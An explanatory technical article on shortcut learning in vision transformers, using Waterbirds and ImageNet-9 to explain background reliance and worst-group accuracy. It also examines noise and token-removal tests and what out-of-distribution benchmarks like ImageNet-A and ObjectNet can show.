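# Shortcut learning in vision transformers: background cues, spurious correlations and failure under distribution shift

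## What is a shortcut, and how does a vision transformer classify an image?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model learns a rule that works on its training data and on similar test data, but fails when an incidental pattern in those data no longer holds. In the standard example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so an image classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach.

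A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small square patches and passing information between them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design by applying the transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The main alternative is the older convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the image.

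The running example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures with two labels, waterbird and landbird. In its training set, nearly all the waterbirds appear in front of water and nearly all the landbirds in front of forest. A model can therefore get most of the labels right using either the bird or the background.

### From pixels to a label

A text transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. A ViT instead uses one vector for each square patch of the image. Cutting an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into patches of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) uses the example of a 384 by 384 pixel image with 16-pixel patches, which gives a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix $E$ converts these values into a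 vector of fixed length $D$, which is also 768 in ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models (12 layers, 86 million parameters). This vector, as it passes through the layers, is the patch's token.

The tokens so far don't record where their patches were in the image, so the network adds a learned position vector to each one. To test what these vectors contribute, Dosovitskiy and colleagues fitted a simple classifier on top of a ViT-Base, using five labelled images per class from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 64.2% with position vectors and 61.4% without them. They call the gap large, and it is for this kind of comparison. But the model without position vectors kept most of its accuracy, so much of this kind of classification can rely on what the patches contain rather than how they are arranged.

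One more token goes in front of the sequence. The class token (often written CLS) has no patch of its own and starts from the same learned vector for every image. With it, the 384-pixel image becomes 577 tokens:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_p^1E;\; x_p^2E;\; \dots;\; x_p^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Here $x_p^i$ is the list of colour values in patch $i$, and $E_{\text{pos}}$ holds the position vectors.

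Up to this point the tokens have had no contact with one another. Contact comes through self-attention. From each token the layer computes three shorter vectors with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ by taking their dot product, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output for token $i$ is the sum of all the values under those weights:

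$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{SA}(z) = Av$$

$D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from getting too large. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$'s value in the output for token $i$. Each layer of ViT-Base runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs. With 577 tokens, each head computes about 333,000 weights.

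A small two-layer network (the MLP) then processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it, so a layer as a whole reads

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

where MSA is the set of attention heads and LN a rescaling step that keeps the numbers stable.

These equations apply the same operations to a patch of lake as to a patch of wing. From the first layer on, every token can draw on every other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers of trained models already spread their weights over most of the image, and that the average distance over which heads attended grew with depth. After a layer or two, the token at the position of the wing may therefore carry information about the water around it, so we can't safely read it as a record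 of its own patch. We can't conclude much from a large weight $A_{ij}$ either, because it only sets how much of one value vector enters a mixture, and later layers may not use that information.

A linear layer takes the final class token and produces one score per class, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For Waterbirds, the layer takes 768 numbers and produces two scores. Some ViTs drop the class token and average all the patch tokens instead. In the original experiments, the two designs worked about equally well once each had a suitable learning rate. With averaging, a lake that fills four fifths of the image supplies four fifths of the terms in the average, whereas with a class token the lake can affect the classifier only through attention.

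### Training and fine-tuning

Training adjusts the parameters of the network, written $\theta$, so as to make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. In classification it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Minimising the sum of these losses over the training images is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and most of the literature on shortcuts means ERM by "standard training". Every image has the same weight in the sum, whatever it shows.

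Researchers rarely train a ViT from scratch on a dataset as small as Waterbirds. They usually pretrain it on a very large collection of images (up to 303 million in the original work) and then fine-tune it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace the pretrained network's classifier with a new linear layer that has one output for each class of the new task, set its weights to zero and continue training on the new images. They often enlarge the images at this stage, from 224 pixels a side to 384. The patches stay the same size, so the grid grows from 14 by 14 to 24 by 24, and the learned position vectors have to be interpolated to fit. A model fine-tuned on Waterbirds therefore starts with features for plumage, water and foliage largely in place, and the average loss on the few thousand bird pictures determines how the new classifier combines them.

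### What makes a rule a shortcut

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts the decision rules a network could implement by the data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others work on the training images but fail on new ones, which is overfitting. A smaller set also works on new test images from the same distribution as the training images, called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test data. Shortcuts are the rules in this smaller set that fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data from a distribution that differs systematically from the training one. The intended solution still works on such data.

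Their toy experiment shows why the i.i.d. test cannot distinguish these last two. They trained a small network to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, so it had learned to classify by location. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because of the way it is built. The available shortcuts therefore depend partly on the architecture as well as on the data.

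The features behind such rules have names too. A core feature belongs to what the label means: Ghosal and colleagues give feather colour and webbed feet as examples for the bird task. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in training but does not define it, as with the water behind a duck. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which deals with choosing algorithms and not with images, offers a sharper version. It splits the input into two parts and calls the second one spurious if

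$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

In words, during training the spurious part contains information about the label $y$ that the core part lacks, but in deployment it adds none. This definition is useful because it specifies two distributions, and the difference between them is the distribution shift. Applied strictly, though, it can exclude the background in Waterbirds, where the species determines the label. If the bird's pixels always determine the species, the background adds no information even in training, and the first condition fails. A network can still rely on the background, since it may recognize lakes more easily than species. The looser definition covers that case and is more useful for image classifiers.

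### Waterbirds and its four groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to control the background. They started with the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which gives the species and a pixel-level outline of the bird for each photograph. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and every other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a dataset of photographs sorted by type of location. The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and the remaining 5% on the other one.

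Label and background together divide the images into four groups. A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, and a minority group is one that breaks the usual pairing. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the sizes of all four groups in each part of the dataset, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the same four training counts.

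| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Accuracy if the model sees only the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 133 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 100% |

The last column follows from arithmetic. A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It is wrong on the other 240, where the bird and background don't match. A classifier that always answers "landbird" scores 76.8%.

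Average accuracy therefore hides the failure almost completely, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For the background-only classifier this is 0%. A classifier that used only the bird and was right 90% of the time in each group would have an average training accuracy five points lower but a worst-group accuracy ninety points higher. Training to minimize average loss often produces a model closer to the background-only classifier. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for a small two-layer network that an easy spurious feature comes to dominate when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

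Worst-group accuracy also guarantees a minimum accuracy under certain distribution shifts. Sagawa and colleagues consider shifts that mix the same groups in new proportions, $\sum_g q_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of images within group $g$ and the $q_g$ are any proportions that add up to one. A model does worst on the mixture that consists entirely of its worst group, so a model with a worst-group accuracy of 80% will score at least 80% however the four groups are mixed, sampling error aside. The guarantee does not extend to a heron in a car park, because no group contains car parks.

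The Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so that even the rare pairings have enough images for a stable estimate. The background-only classifier gets exactly half of the 5,794 test images right. But when Sagawa and colleagues report an average test accuracy, they weight the four groups by their shares of the training set, which raises the classifier's score to 95.0%. A model can therefore have a high average test accuracy on Waterbirds while ignoring the bird entirely, and two papers that average differently can report very different numbers for the same model.

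According to *AIM* (2025), the two common variants have 95% and 100% matching backgrounds. In the harder 100% variant, the bird rule and the background rule both fit every training example, as shape and location did for the stars and moons, so the labels don't favour either rule. In the 95% variant, only 240 pictures contradict the background rule, and only 56 of those show a waterbird.

### When the background is evidence

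In the training distribution, a water background is very good evidence that the bird is a waterbird. Of the 4,795 training images, 1,113 (23%) are labelled "waterbird", but among the 1,241 with water in the background the share is 85% (1,057 images). If the bird is small, blurred or half hidden, a classifier that ignored the background would make more mistakes on images from the same distribution. In the test set, water looks the same but is no longer correlated with the label, so seeing it leaves the probability of a waterbird unchanged at 22%.

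In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object for this reason to calling every frequent pairing of object and background spurious. Context can help: a viewer may identify a dog by the owners standing beside it, and a natural setting helps with a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly covered. It can also mislead, as when a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa could be mistaken for a snow leopard. They also cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues on part of ImageNet, in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained on the objects had misclassified. The usual pairings hold in those photographs, so the figure measures how useful the background is when the distribution does not shift. It does show that a model deprived of all context loses accuracy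 on ordinary images.

The meaning of "spurious" is less settled than the formulas make it look. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on a causal notion. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it does not generalise beyond the training data (126 papers), followed by its not being relevant to the task (104). No correlation holds under every conceivable distribution, and Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely specify which distributions they mean. They also point out that in Waterbirds the background is simply assumed to be irrelevant to telling the two kinds of bird apart.

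That assumption is better understood as specifying the shift the classifier should survive, in which birds appear in front of the wrong scenery as often as the right one. It is false as a description of birds, since ducks do live on water. The requirement is reasonable for a classifier that has to recognise a stray gull in a forest, but not for one that will only sort photographs from a fixed camera on a lake shore. Relying on scenery may do no harm there until somebody moves the camera.

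## How can one test whether a classifier uses the background?

If a bird classifier starts to fail after somebody moves the camera, the new background may be the cause, but the light, the distance and the birds may have changed as well. To isolate the effect of the background, researchers change it while keeping the object the same, and measure how much the prediction changes. A larger change means the model relies more on the background. Waterbirds allows only a partial test, because its groups contain different birds and it has only two kinds of scenery.

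### ImageNet-9, variant by variant

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, applied this idea to ordinary photographs. They merged 370 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) to make ImageNet-9. Its test set has 450 images per class, so random guessing gives 11.1% accuracy. They then made seven edited versions of the test set.

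For two of these, they located the object with ImageNet's bounding boxes, rectangles that annotators drew around it. For the other five, they used GrabCut, an algorithm that traces the object's outline. The last column below gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on a larger set of unedited images from the same nine classes.

| Variant | Object | Background | Accuracy |
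|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with copies of a strip of background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From an image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class | 75.6% |
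| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in a fixed order | 71.2% |

The two Only-BG sets contain no objects. Only-BG-B replaces the object's bounding box with a black rectangle, while Only-BG-T hides the gap by tiling the picture with the largest strip of background outside the box. Xiao and colleagues chose this crude method over a neural network that fills in missing regions, because such a network might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. The ResNet-50 scores well above chance on both sets, so the background contains information about the class that the network can extract. A little of that information may come from the size of the box, since a network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on these sets. The larger limitation is that both sets test the network only when the object is missing, and it might ignore the same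 background when the object is visible.

Only-FG does the reverse, keeping the object and replacing the background with black. The network loses 12 points of accuracy, but we can't tell from this number whether the cause is the missing background or the unfamiliar black surroundings.

No-FG images retain some information about the object, because GrabCut leaves a silhouette, and the silhouette of a fish is good evidence of a fish. The ResNet-50 gets 55.8% on No-FG and 34.0% on Only-BG-B. (The difference is almost 22 points in the paper's results table but about 13 in its text.) Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's use of shape, but it may also arise because a silhouette covers less of the picture than the rectangle in Only-BG-B and so leaves more scenery visible. A high score on No-FG can therefore come from the background, the outline or both, which makes it a poor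 measure of background reliance.

The three Mixed sets paste the object onto a background taken from Only-BG-T. The network is less accurate on Mixed-Rand than on Only-FG, which suggests that a wrong background lowers accuracy more than a missing one. Mixed-Next is harder still because its backgrounds always come from a wrong class, whereas about one in nine Mixed-Rand images gets a background from the correct class by chance, if all nine classes are equally likely.

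### The background gap

The standard measure from ImageNet-9 is the background gap:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 in the table falls by 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 percentage points when a random background replaces a suitable one. On a test set of 4,050 images, that is about 580 fewer correct answers.

The test subtracts Mixed-Rand accuracy from Mixed-Same accuracy, rather than from accuracy on the original images, because Mixed-Rand images differ from the originals in more than their backgrounds. The pasted objects have rough edges and may carry traces of the old background. Mixed-Same images are made by the same cutting and pasting, so they have these flaws too, and the subtraction cancels their effect if they lower accuracy equally in both sets.

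The control changes the conclusion considerably. Xiao and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that had been through the usual training on all of ImageNet. It scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. We can split the total loss of each network into two parts:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original to Mixed-Same | Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
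| The nine broad classes | 6.4 | 14.3 | 20.7 |
| All of ImageNet | 13.9 | 6.0 | 19.9 |

The two networks look almost equally dependent on the background when measured by total loss, but the background gap of one is more than twice that of the other. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points in a separate experiment, and adding images of the same classes hardly reduced it at all.

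The subtraction may not cancel the flaws exactly, because a rough edge may do more harm when the background also suggests the wrong class. The gap can also understate the effect of the background because the classes are very broad. An albatross in a bamboo forest counts as a bird on a bird background, so Mixed-Same includes some of the mismatches that Waterbirds was built to create.

Xiao and colleagues also report that a ResNet-50 needs the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. They count an image if the network gets the original right and the Mixed-Rand version wrong, without using the Mixed-Same version as a control. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the originals to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where the background's class is unchanged, so cutting and pasting probably accounts for part of the 35%. They also searched for the worst background for each object and found that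 87.5% of objects had at least one that made a network predict the background's class. This result is little evidence of how often an ordinary change of background would cause an error.

Published gaps for vision transformers vary widely. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) reports 88.49 − 81.68 = 6.81 points for ViT-L/16, a large model pretrained on about 14 million images. *OAMixer* (Kang, Mo and Shin, 2022) reports 63.31 − 39.56 = 23.75 points for DeiT-T, a much smaller transformer. ViT-L/16 classified 96.7% of the original images correctly, and DeiT-T 70.6%. The gap therefore depends on the particular trained model, and one value can't represent the whole architecture. Small differences between papers also mean little, since Paul and Chen list 7.3 points for a ResNet-50 while Xiao and colleagues list 6.0.

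### Adding noise to one region at a time

A less drastic test degrades only one part of the picture. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset for this purpose called RIVAL10, with about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. Paid annotators outlined the object in each photograph. The researchers kept each pretrained network's features fixed and trained only a linear classifier for the ten classes on top. Every network reached more than 90% accuracy, so differences in the test do not simply reflect differences in overall accuracy.

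Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let $n$ be random Gaussian noise. The two degraded images are

$$\tilde x_{fg} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad \tilde x_{bg} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot (1-m))$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and "clip" keeps the values in the valid range. Moayeri and colleagues used seven noise strengths and drew fresh noise ten times per image at each strength. With $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$ as the accuracies under noise on the object and on the background, and $\bar a$ as their mean, they define relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) as

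$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

The numerator is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest difference possible for the mean of the two accuracies. Suppose a model scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object. The mean is 80%, the largest possible difference is 40 points, and RFS is 0.5. A model that scores 60% and 40% also has a difference of 20 points, but its mean is 50% and the largest possible difference is 100 points, so its RFS is 0.2. This scaling lets one compare models that tolerate noise to different degrees.

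Transformers were generally more robust to noise than ResNets, but not always more sensitive to the object. At low noise, their RFS was sometimes lower than that of ResNets. As the noise got stronger, the transformers' RFS rose while the ResNets' stayed roughly constant. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift attention away from a corrupted region. The pattern fits this explanation, but accuracies alone aren't enough to establish the mechanism.

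The RFS also varied widely among the transformers. DeiT models had a much lower RFS than the original ViTs, which Moayeri and colleagues attributed to the heavy random alterations of DeiT's training images. But the original ViTs were also trained on a larger collection, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the alterations from that of the collection. Larger patches (32 pixels a side instead of 16) also lowered the RFS, as did contrastive training, which teaches a network which images, or which images and captions, belong together. In nearly every model, the RFS depended on the class of the object. For ships, noise on the background often reduced accuracy more than noise on the ship.

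The researchers also replaced the whole background with grey, and transformers kept most of their accuracy. When the researchers trained new linear classifiers on the grey-background images, only those that used transformer features lost no accuracy. So a transformer can respond to the background and still encode enough information about the object to classify the image without the background.

RFS is also ambiguous, because noise disturbs the model as well as removing information. In a transformer, the noise can spread from background tokens to object tokens through attention. A model could therefore misclassify a ship on a noisy lake even if it never used the lake as evidence for the ship. If the noise is weak, the lake stays recognisable, so a model that does rely on it could still classify the ship correctly.

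### Removing one token at a time

Transformers allow a test that convolutional networks do not. A ViT processes a set of tokens, so one can delete a patch without putting anything in its place. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, turned this into a diagnosis for single images, which Transactions on Machine Learning Research published in April 2026. For a ViT-B/16 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 196 patch tokens, it works as follows:

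1. Run the complete image through the network and record $\hat y$, the probability of the correct class.
2. Delete token $k$ from the input, run the network on the other 195 and record the new probability $\hat y_{-k}$.
3. Compute the influence of the token, $\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$. It is positive if the deletion made the network less confident in the correct class.
4. Repeat this for all 196 tokens, then compare the influences inside the object's bounding box with those outside.

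The comparison produces two scores, which Kang and colleagues call token spuriosity indices (TSI):

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_k \text{ outside the box}}{\text{mean of } \Delta_k \text{ inside the box}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max \Delta_k \text{ outside the box}}{\max \Delta_k \text{ inside the box}}$$

A value above 1 is treated as a sign of spurious correlation. M-TSI responds to a single influential patch, such as one containing part of a watermark, a cue that the ImageNet-W dataset isolates. A-TSI compares averages, so it can be low even when a large outside region has more total influence than the object. For example, if an object's box covers 40 patches and 156 lie outside it, an A-TSI of 0.37 (the supervised model's mean for small objects) means that the influences of the outside patches add up to 1.4 times those inside.

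Kang and colleagues applied the method to the ImageNet validation set, excluding 11,221 images in which the box covered more than 160 patches. They compared three models with the same architecture but different training. One learned from labels in the usual way. The other two, DINO and MAE (masked autoencoder), learned without labels. DINO trains a student network to match a teacher network, and MAE learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

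| Training method | Mean M-TSI, all three models right | Mean M-TSI, at least one wrong | Mean A-TSI, all three right | Mean A-TSI, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

On the 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly, DINO's scores were about half those of the other two. The training method can therefore change where the influential patches lie without a change in architecture. Kang and colleagues suggest that DINO may be the more robust model, but they did not test this by changing the backgrounds, and they had only one model per training method. They also conclude that misclassified images contain more spurious features. M-TSI is higher on those images for all three models, which supports the conclusion, but A-TSI is higher only for DINO and lower for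 the other two.

The classes with the highest M-TSI show how much the score depends on the annotated box. Among correctly classified images, the top three for every model were the space bar, the puck and the ping-pong ball. The box around a space bar leaves out the rest of the keyboard, which is hardly a misleading clue. Pucks and balls may fill a single patch, so the network has to infer them from the players and the playing surface. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring images and found four common causes: inconsistent boxes, other objects that usually accompany the target, very small targets and classes that look alike. Only some of these are shortcuts. They acknowledge that the score measures influence from outside the box, which is only a proxy for reliance on spurious features.

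They also tested the method on three ViTs fine-tuned to classify breast masses in mammograms from the VinDr-Mammo dataset, comparing influences inside and outside the breast. In some images with high scores, the influential patches lay over fatty tissue of the chest. The paper shows a handful of examples and gives no rate for the whole dataset, so the case demonstrates a use for the method but doesn't establish how often these classifiers rely on the wrong tissue.

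Removing one token at a time can miss a classifier's reliance on backgrounds that span many patches, like those in Waterbirds. Suppose a lake fills 150 patches and a classifier predicts "waterbird" solely because of it. Deleting one patch leaves 149 patches of lake, so the prediction may barely change, and each patch's measured influence is then close to zero. Replacing the whole lake with forest would reveal the reliance. Token removal is better suited to cues that occupy one or two patches, which a test that changes the entire background cannot isolate.

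### Unusual inputs and imperfect masks

Deleting any part of an image produces an input unlike those in the training data, and the edit itself may affect the network's prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) tested this by removing 16-pixel patches from ImageNet images, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for a small ViT. With a quarter of the image removed, the ResNet's wrong predictions already had little to do with the original object. With half blacked out at random, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes that resemble the black pattern, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Most of the ViT's predictions stayed the same, and those that changed were usually for a related class.

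One reason to distrust results on Only-FG and Only-BG-B is that both contain large black areas, which may themselves affect accuracy. One precaution is to vary the filler. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a paper on objects in unlikely settings, places cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise with the frequency profile of natural images. If accuracy depends heavily on the filler, the missing background can't fully explain a drop in accuracy.

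Dropping tokens avoids the need for filler. Kang and colleagues argue that the shortened input also stays within the model's natural input space, but that claim is too strong for a model that always received all 196 patches in training. An experiment by Jain and colleagues provides a better argument for dropping tokens. They retrained a ResNet and a ViT on images with half the patches missing, which greatly changed how the ResNet reacted to deletions but hardly changed how the ViT did.

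Masks also limit what these tests can show. A bounding box around a heron can include much of the surrounding lake, which a test based on boxes then counts as part of the bird. Kang and colleagues repeated their analysis with outlines for 12,419 images. The scores usually changed by less than 0.05, but the differences were larger for diagonal or sparse shapes. Even a perfect outline doesn't distinguish scenery from other objects in the background. The UrbanCars dataset varies backgrounds and co-occurring objects separately.

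Two reasonable tests can therefore give different results for the same image. Kang and colleagues compared their scores with a noise test similar to RIVAL10's on 4,375 images. In 60% to 80% of the images, depending on the model and the score, the two methods agreed on whether the region outside the object mattered more than the object. Some of this agreement would arise by chance if most images fell on the same side of both thresholds.

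### Reading a map and changing the pixels

All the tests so far are interventions, which change the input and record the effect on the output. A relevance map instead estimates how much each region of a single image contributed to the prediction, usually as a heat map. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, uses the gradients of the class score to weight the network's internal features. Attention maps display the attention weights, and other methods give each patch a score. These maps take little compute, often needing a single pass through the network where token removal needs 197. If a lake is bright on the map, this suggests that the classifier used the lake, but testing that requires changing the lake in the image and measuring the effect on the prediction.

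Adding noise to parts of an image can reveal differences between models that saliency maps do not show. Moayeri and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with the object outlines in RIVAL10 and found that the average overlap was similar across models. But the same models differed widely in their sensitivity to noise on the object or the background.

Kang and colleagues recomputed their spuriosity scores from Grad-CAM maps instead of token removal. On correctly classified images, the correlation between the two versions was at most 0.08 for A-TSI and between 0.20 and 0.33 for M-TSI across the three models. With attention maps, the A-TSI correlation was 0.81 for DINO but only 0.23 for the supervised model. They also masked the 20 patches that each method ranked as most important. In the supervised model, this lowered confidence by an average of 0.20 for patches chosen by token removal and 0.11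 for those chosen by Grad-CAM. This comparison somewhat favours token removal, which selects patches by nearly the same operation that the test performs.

Testing for background use is difficult partly because self-attention mixes information across tokens. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran classifiers on pairs of Waterbirds images with the same bird and different backgrounds. They replaced the first image's background tokens with those from the second at one layer at a time, then ran the remaining layers. In the early layers of a ViT-B/16, this swap reversed most of the background's effect on the prediction. In the median image, the swap stopped working about 57% of the way through the network, by which point the effect no longer depended mainly on the tokens where the background had entered. A map of the later layers can therefore show low values over the background even though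 changing the background's pixels would change the prediction.

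## What does a low score on an out-of-distribution benchmark show?

The background gap and the noise tests keep the object and change its background. Papers on shortcuts more often report accuracy on ready-made test sets for ImageNet classifiers, six of which are common. In these sets, the object, viewpoint or style usually changes along with the background.

| Test set | Images | Main differences from ImageNet | Can a fall in accuracy be put down to background? |
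|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs on which a ResNet-50 failed | Background, clutter, object size, pose, texture | In part, after cropping |
| ObjectNet | Household objects posed in people's homes | Room, rotation, viewpoint, clutter, camera | In part, after cropping |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, sculptures | Style, texture, often a plain background | No |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings | Colour, texture, usually a blank background | No |
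| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected by the original recipe | Small, unplanned differences in selection | No |
| SI-Score | Objects composed onto backgrounds | Size, position or rotation, varied separately | No |

### Photographs chosen because a network failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from photographs that image classifiers got wrong. They downloaded user-labelled photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They kept a photograph only if the networks got every crop wrong and gave the correct class a probability of at most 15%. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs and kept 80. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in 200 classes. The researchers estimate that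 people recognise about 90% of the images, whereas DenseNet-121, a convolutional network not used in the selection, gets about 2% right.

This procedure collects failures of every kind. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, the researchers concluded that networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, which are background shortcuts. But they also saw networks mistake digital clocks for keyboards and rely too heavily on colour and texture. The dataset does not label the cause of each error.

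A score also depends on which network, if any, was used to filter the benchmark's images. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32 that both scored 75.75% on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, which was filtered with a ResNet-50, the ResNet-50 scored 0.2% and the transformer 9.6%. The ResNet-50 did better on ObjectNet, which was not filtered that way, scoring 36.2% against the transformer's 30.9%.

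A model with a higher ImageNet-A score does not necessarily rely less on backgrounds. Paul and Chen found that ViT-L/16 scored 28.1%, more than four times the score of BiT, a large convolutional network. But ViT-L/16 also had a larger background gap, at 6.8 points compared with BiT's 4.6.

### What cropping can separate

Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested how much an object's surroundings affect accuracy in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. Volunteers drew a box around the object in each ImageNet-A image. When the researchers cropped each image to its box and enlarged it to the usual input size, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2%. Cropping removed background but also made the object bigger, so the gain may not be due to the background alone.

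Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test that kept the object at roughly its original size. For example, an object that measured 107 by 73 pixels in the resized photograph went into the network as a 112-pixel image instead of a 224-pixel one. Accuracy in this test was 16.9%. They attribute this part of the gain mainly to the removal of background and the remaining 8.2 points mainly to the larger object.

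The split is less clean than it looks, because the images were selected so that the network used to choose them got every one wrong. Almost any change will then turn some of the errors into correct answers. A ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on larger images classified 3.9% correctly with no background removed. A fairer comparison uses networks that played no part in the selection. The accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a stronger convolutional network, rose from 38.1% to 49.3% after cropping, with a smaller input size to partly offset the enlargement that cropping causes. So the surroundings cause some of the errors, but this network still failed on about half of the cropped images.

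### ObjectNet and its many changes

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to a controlled experiment. The researchers paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned each worker one of four rooms, one of 50 object rotations and one of three camera angles, so that a kettle would appear in bedrooms and on its side as well as upright in kitchens. The researchers kept 50,000 photographs of 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared classes, six convolutional networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

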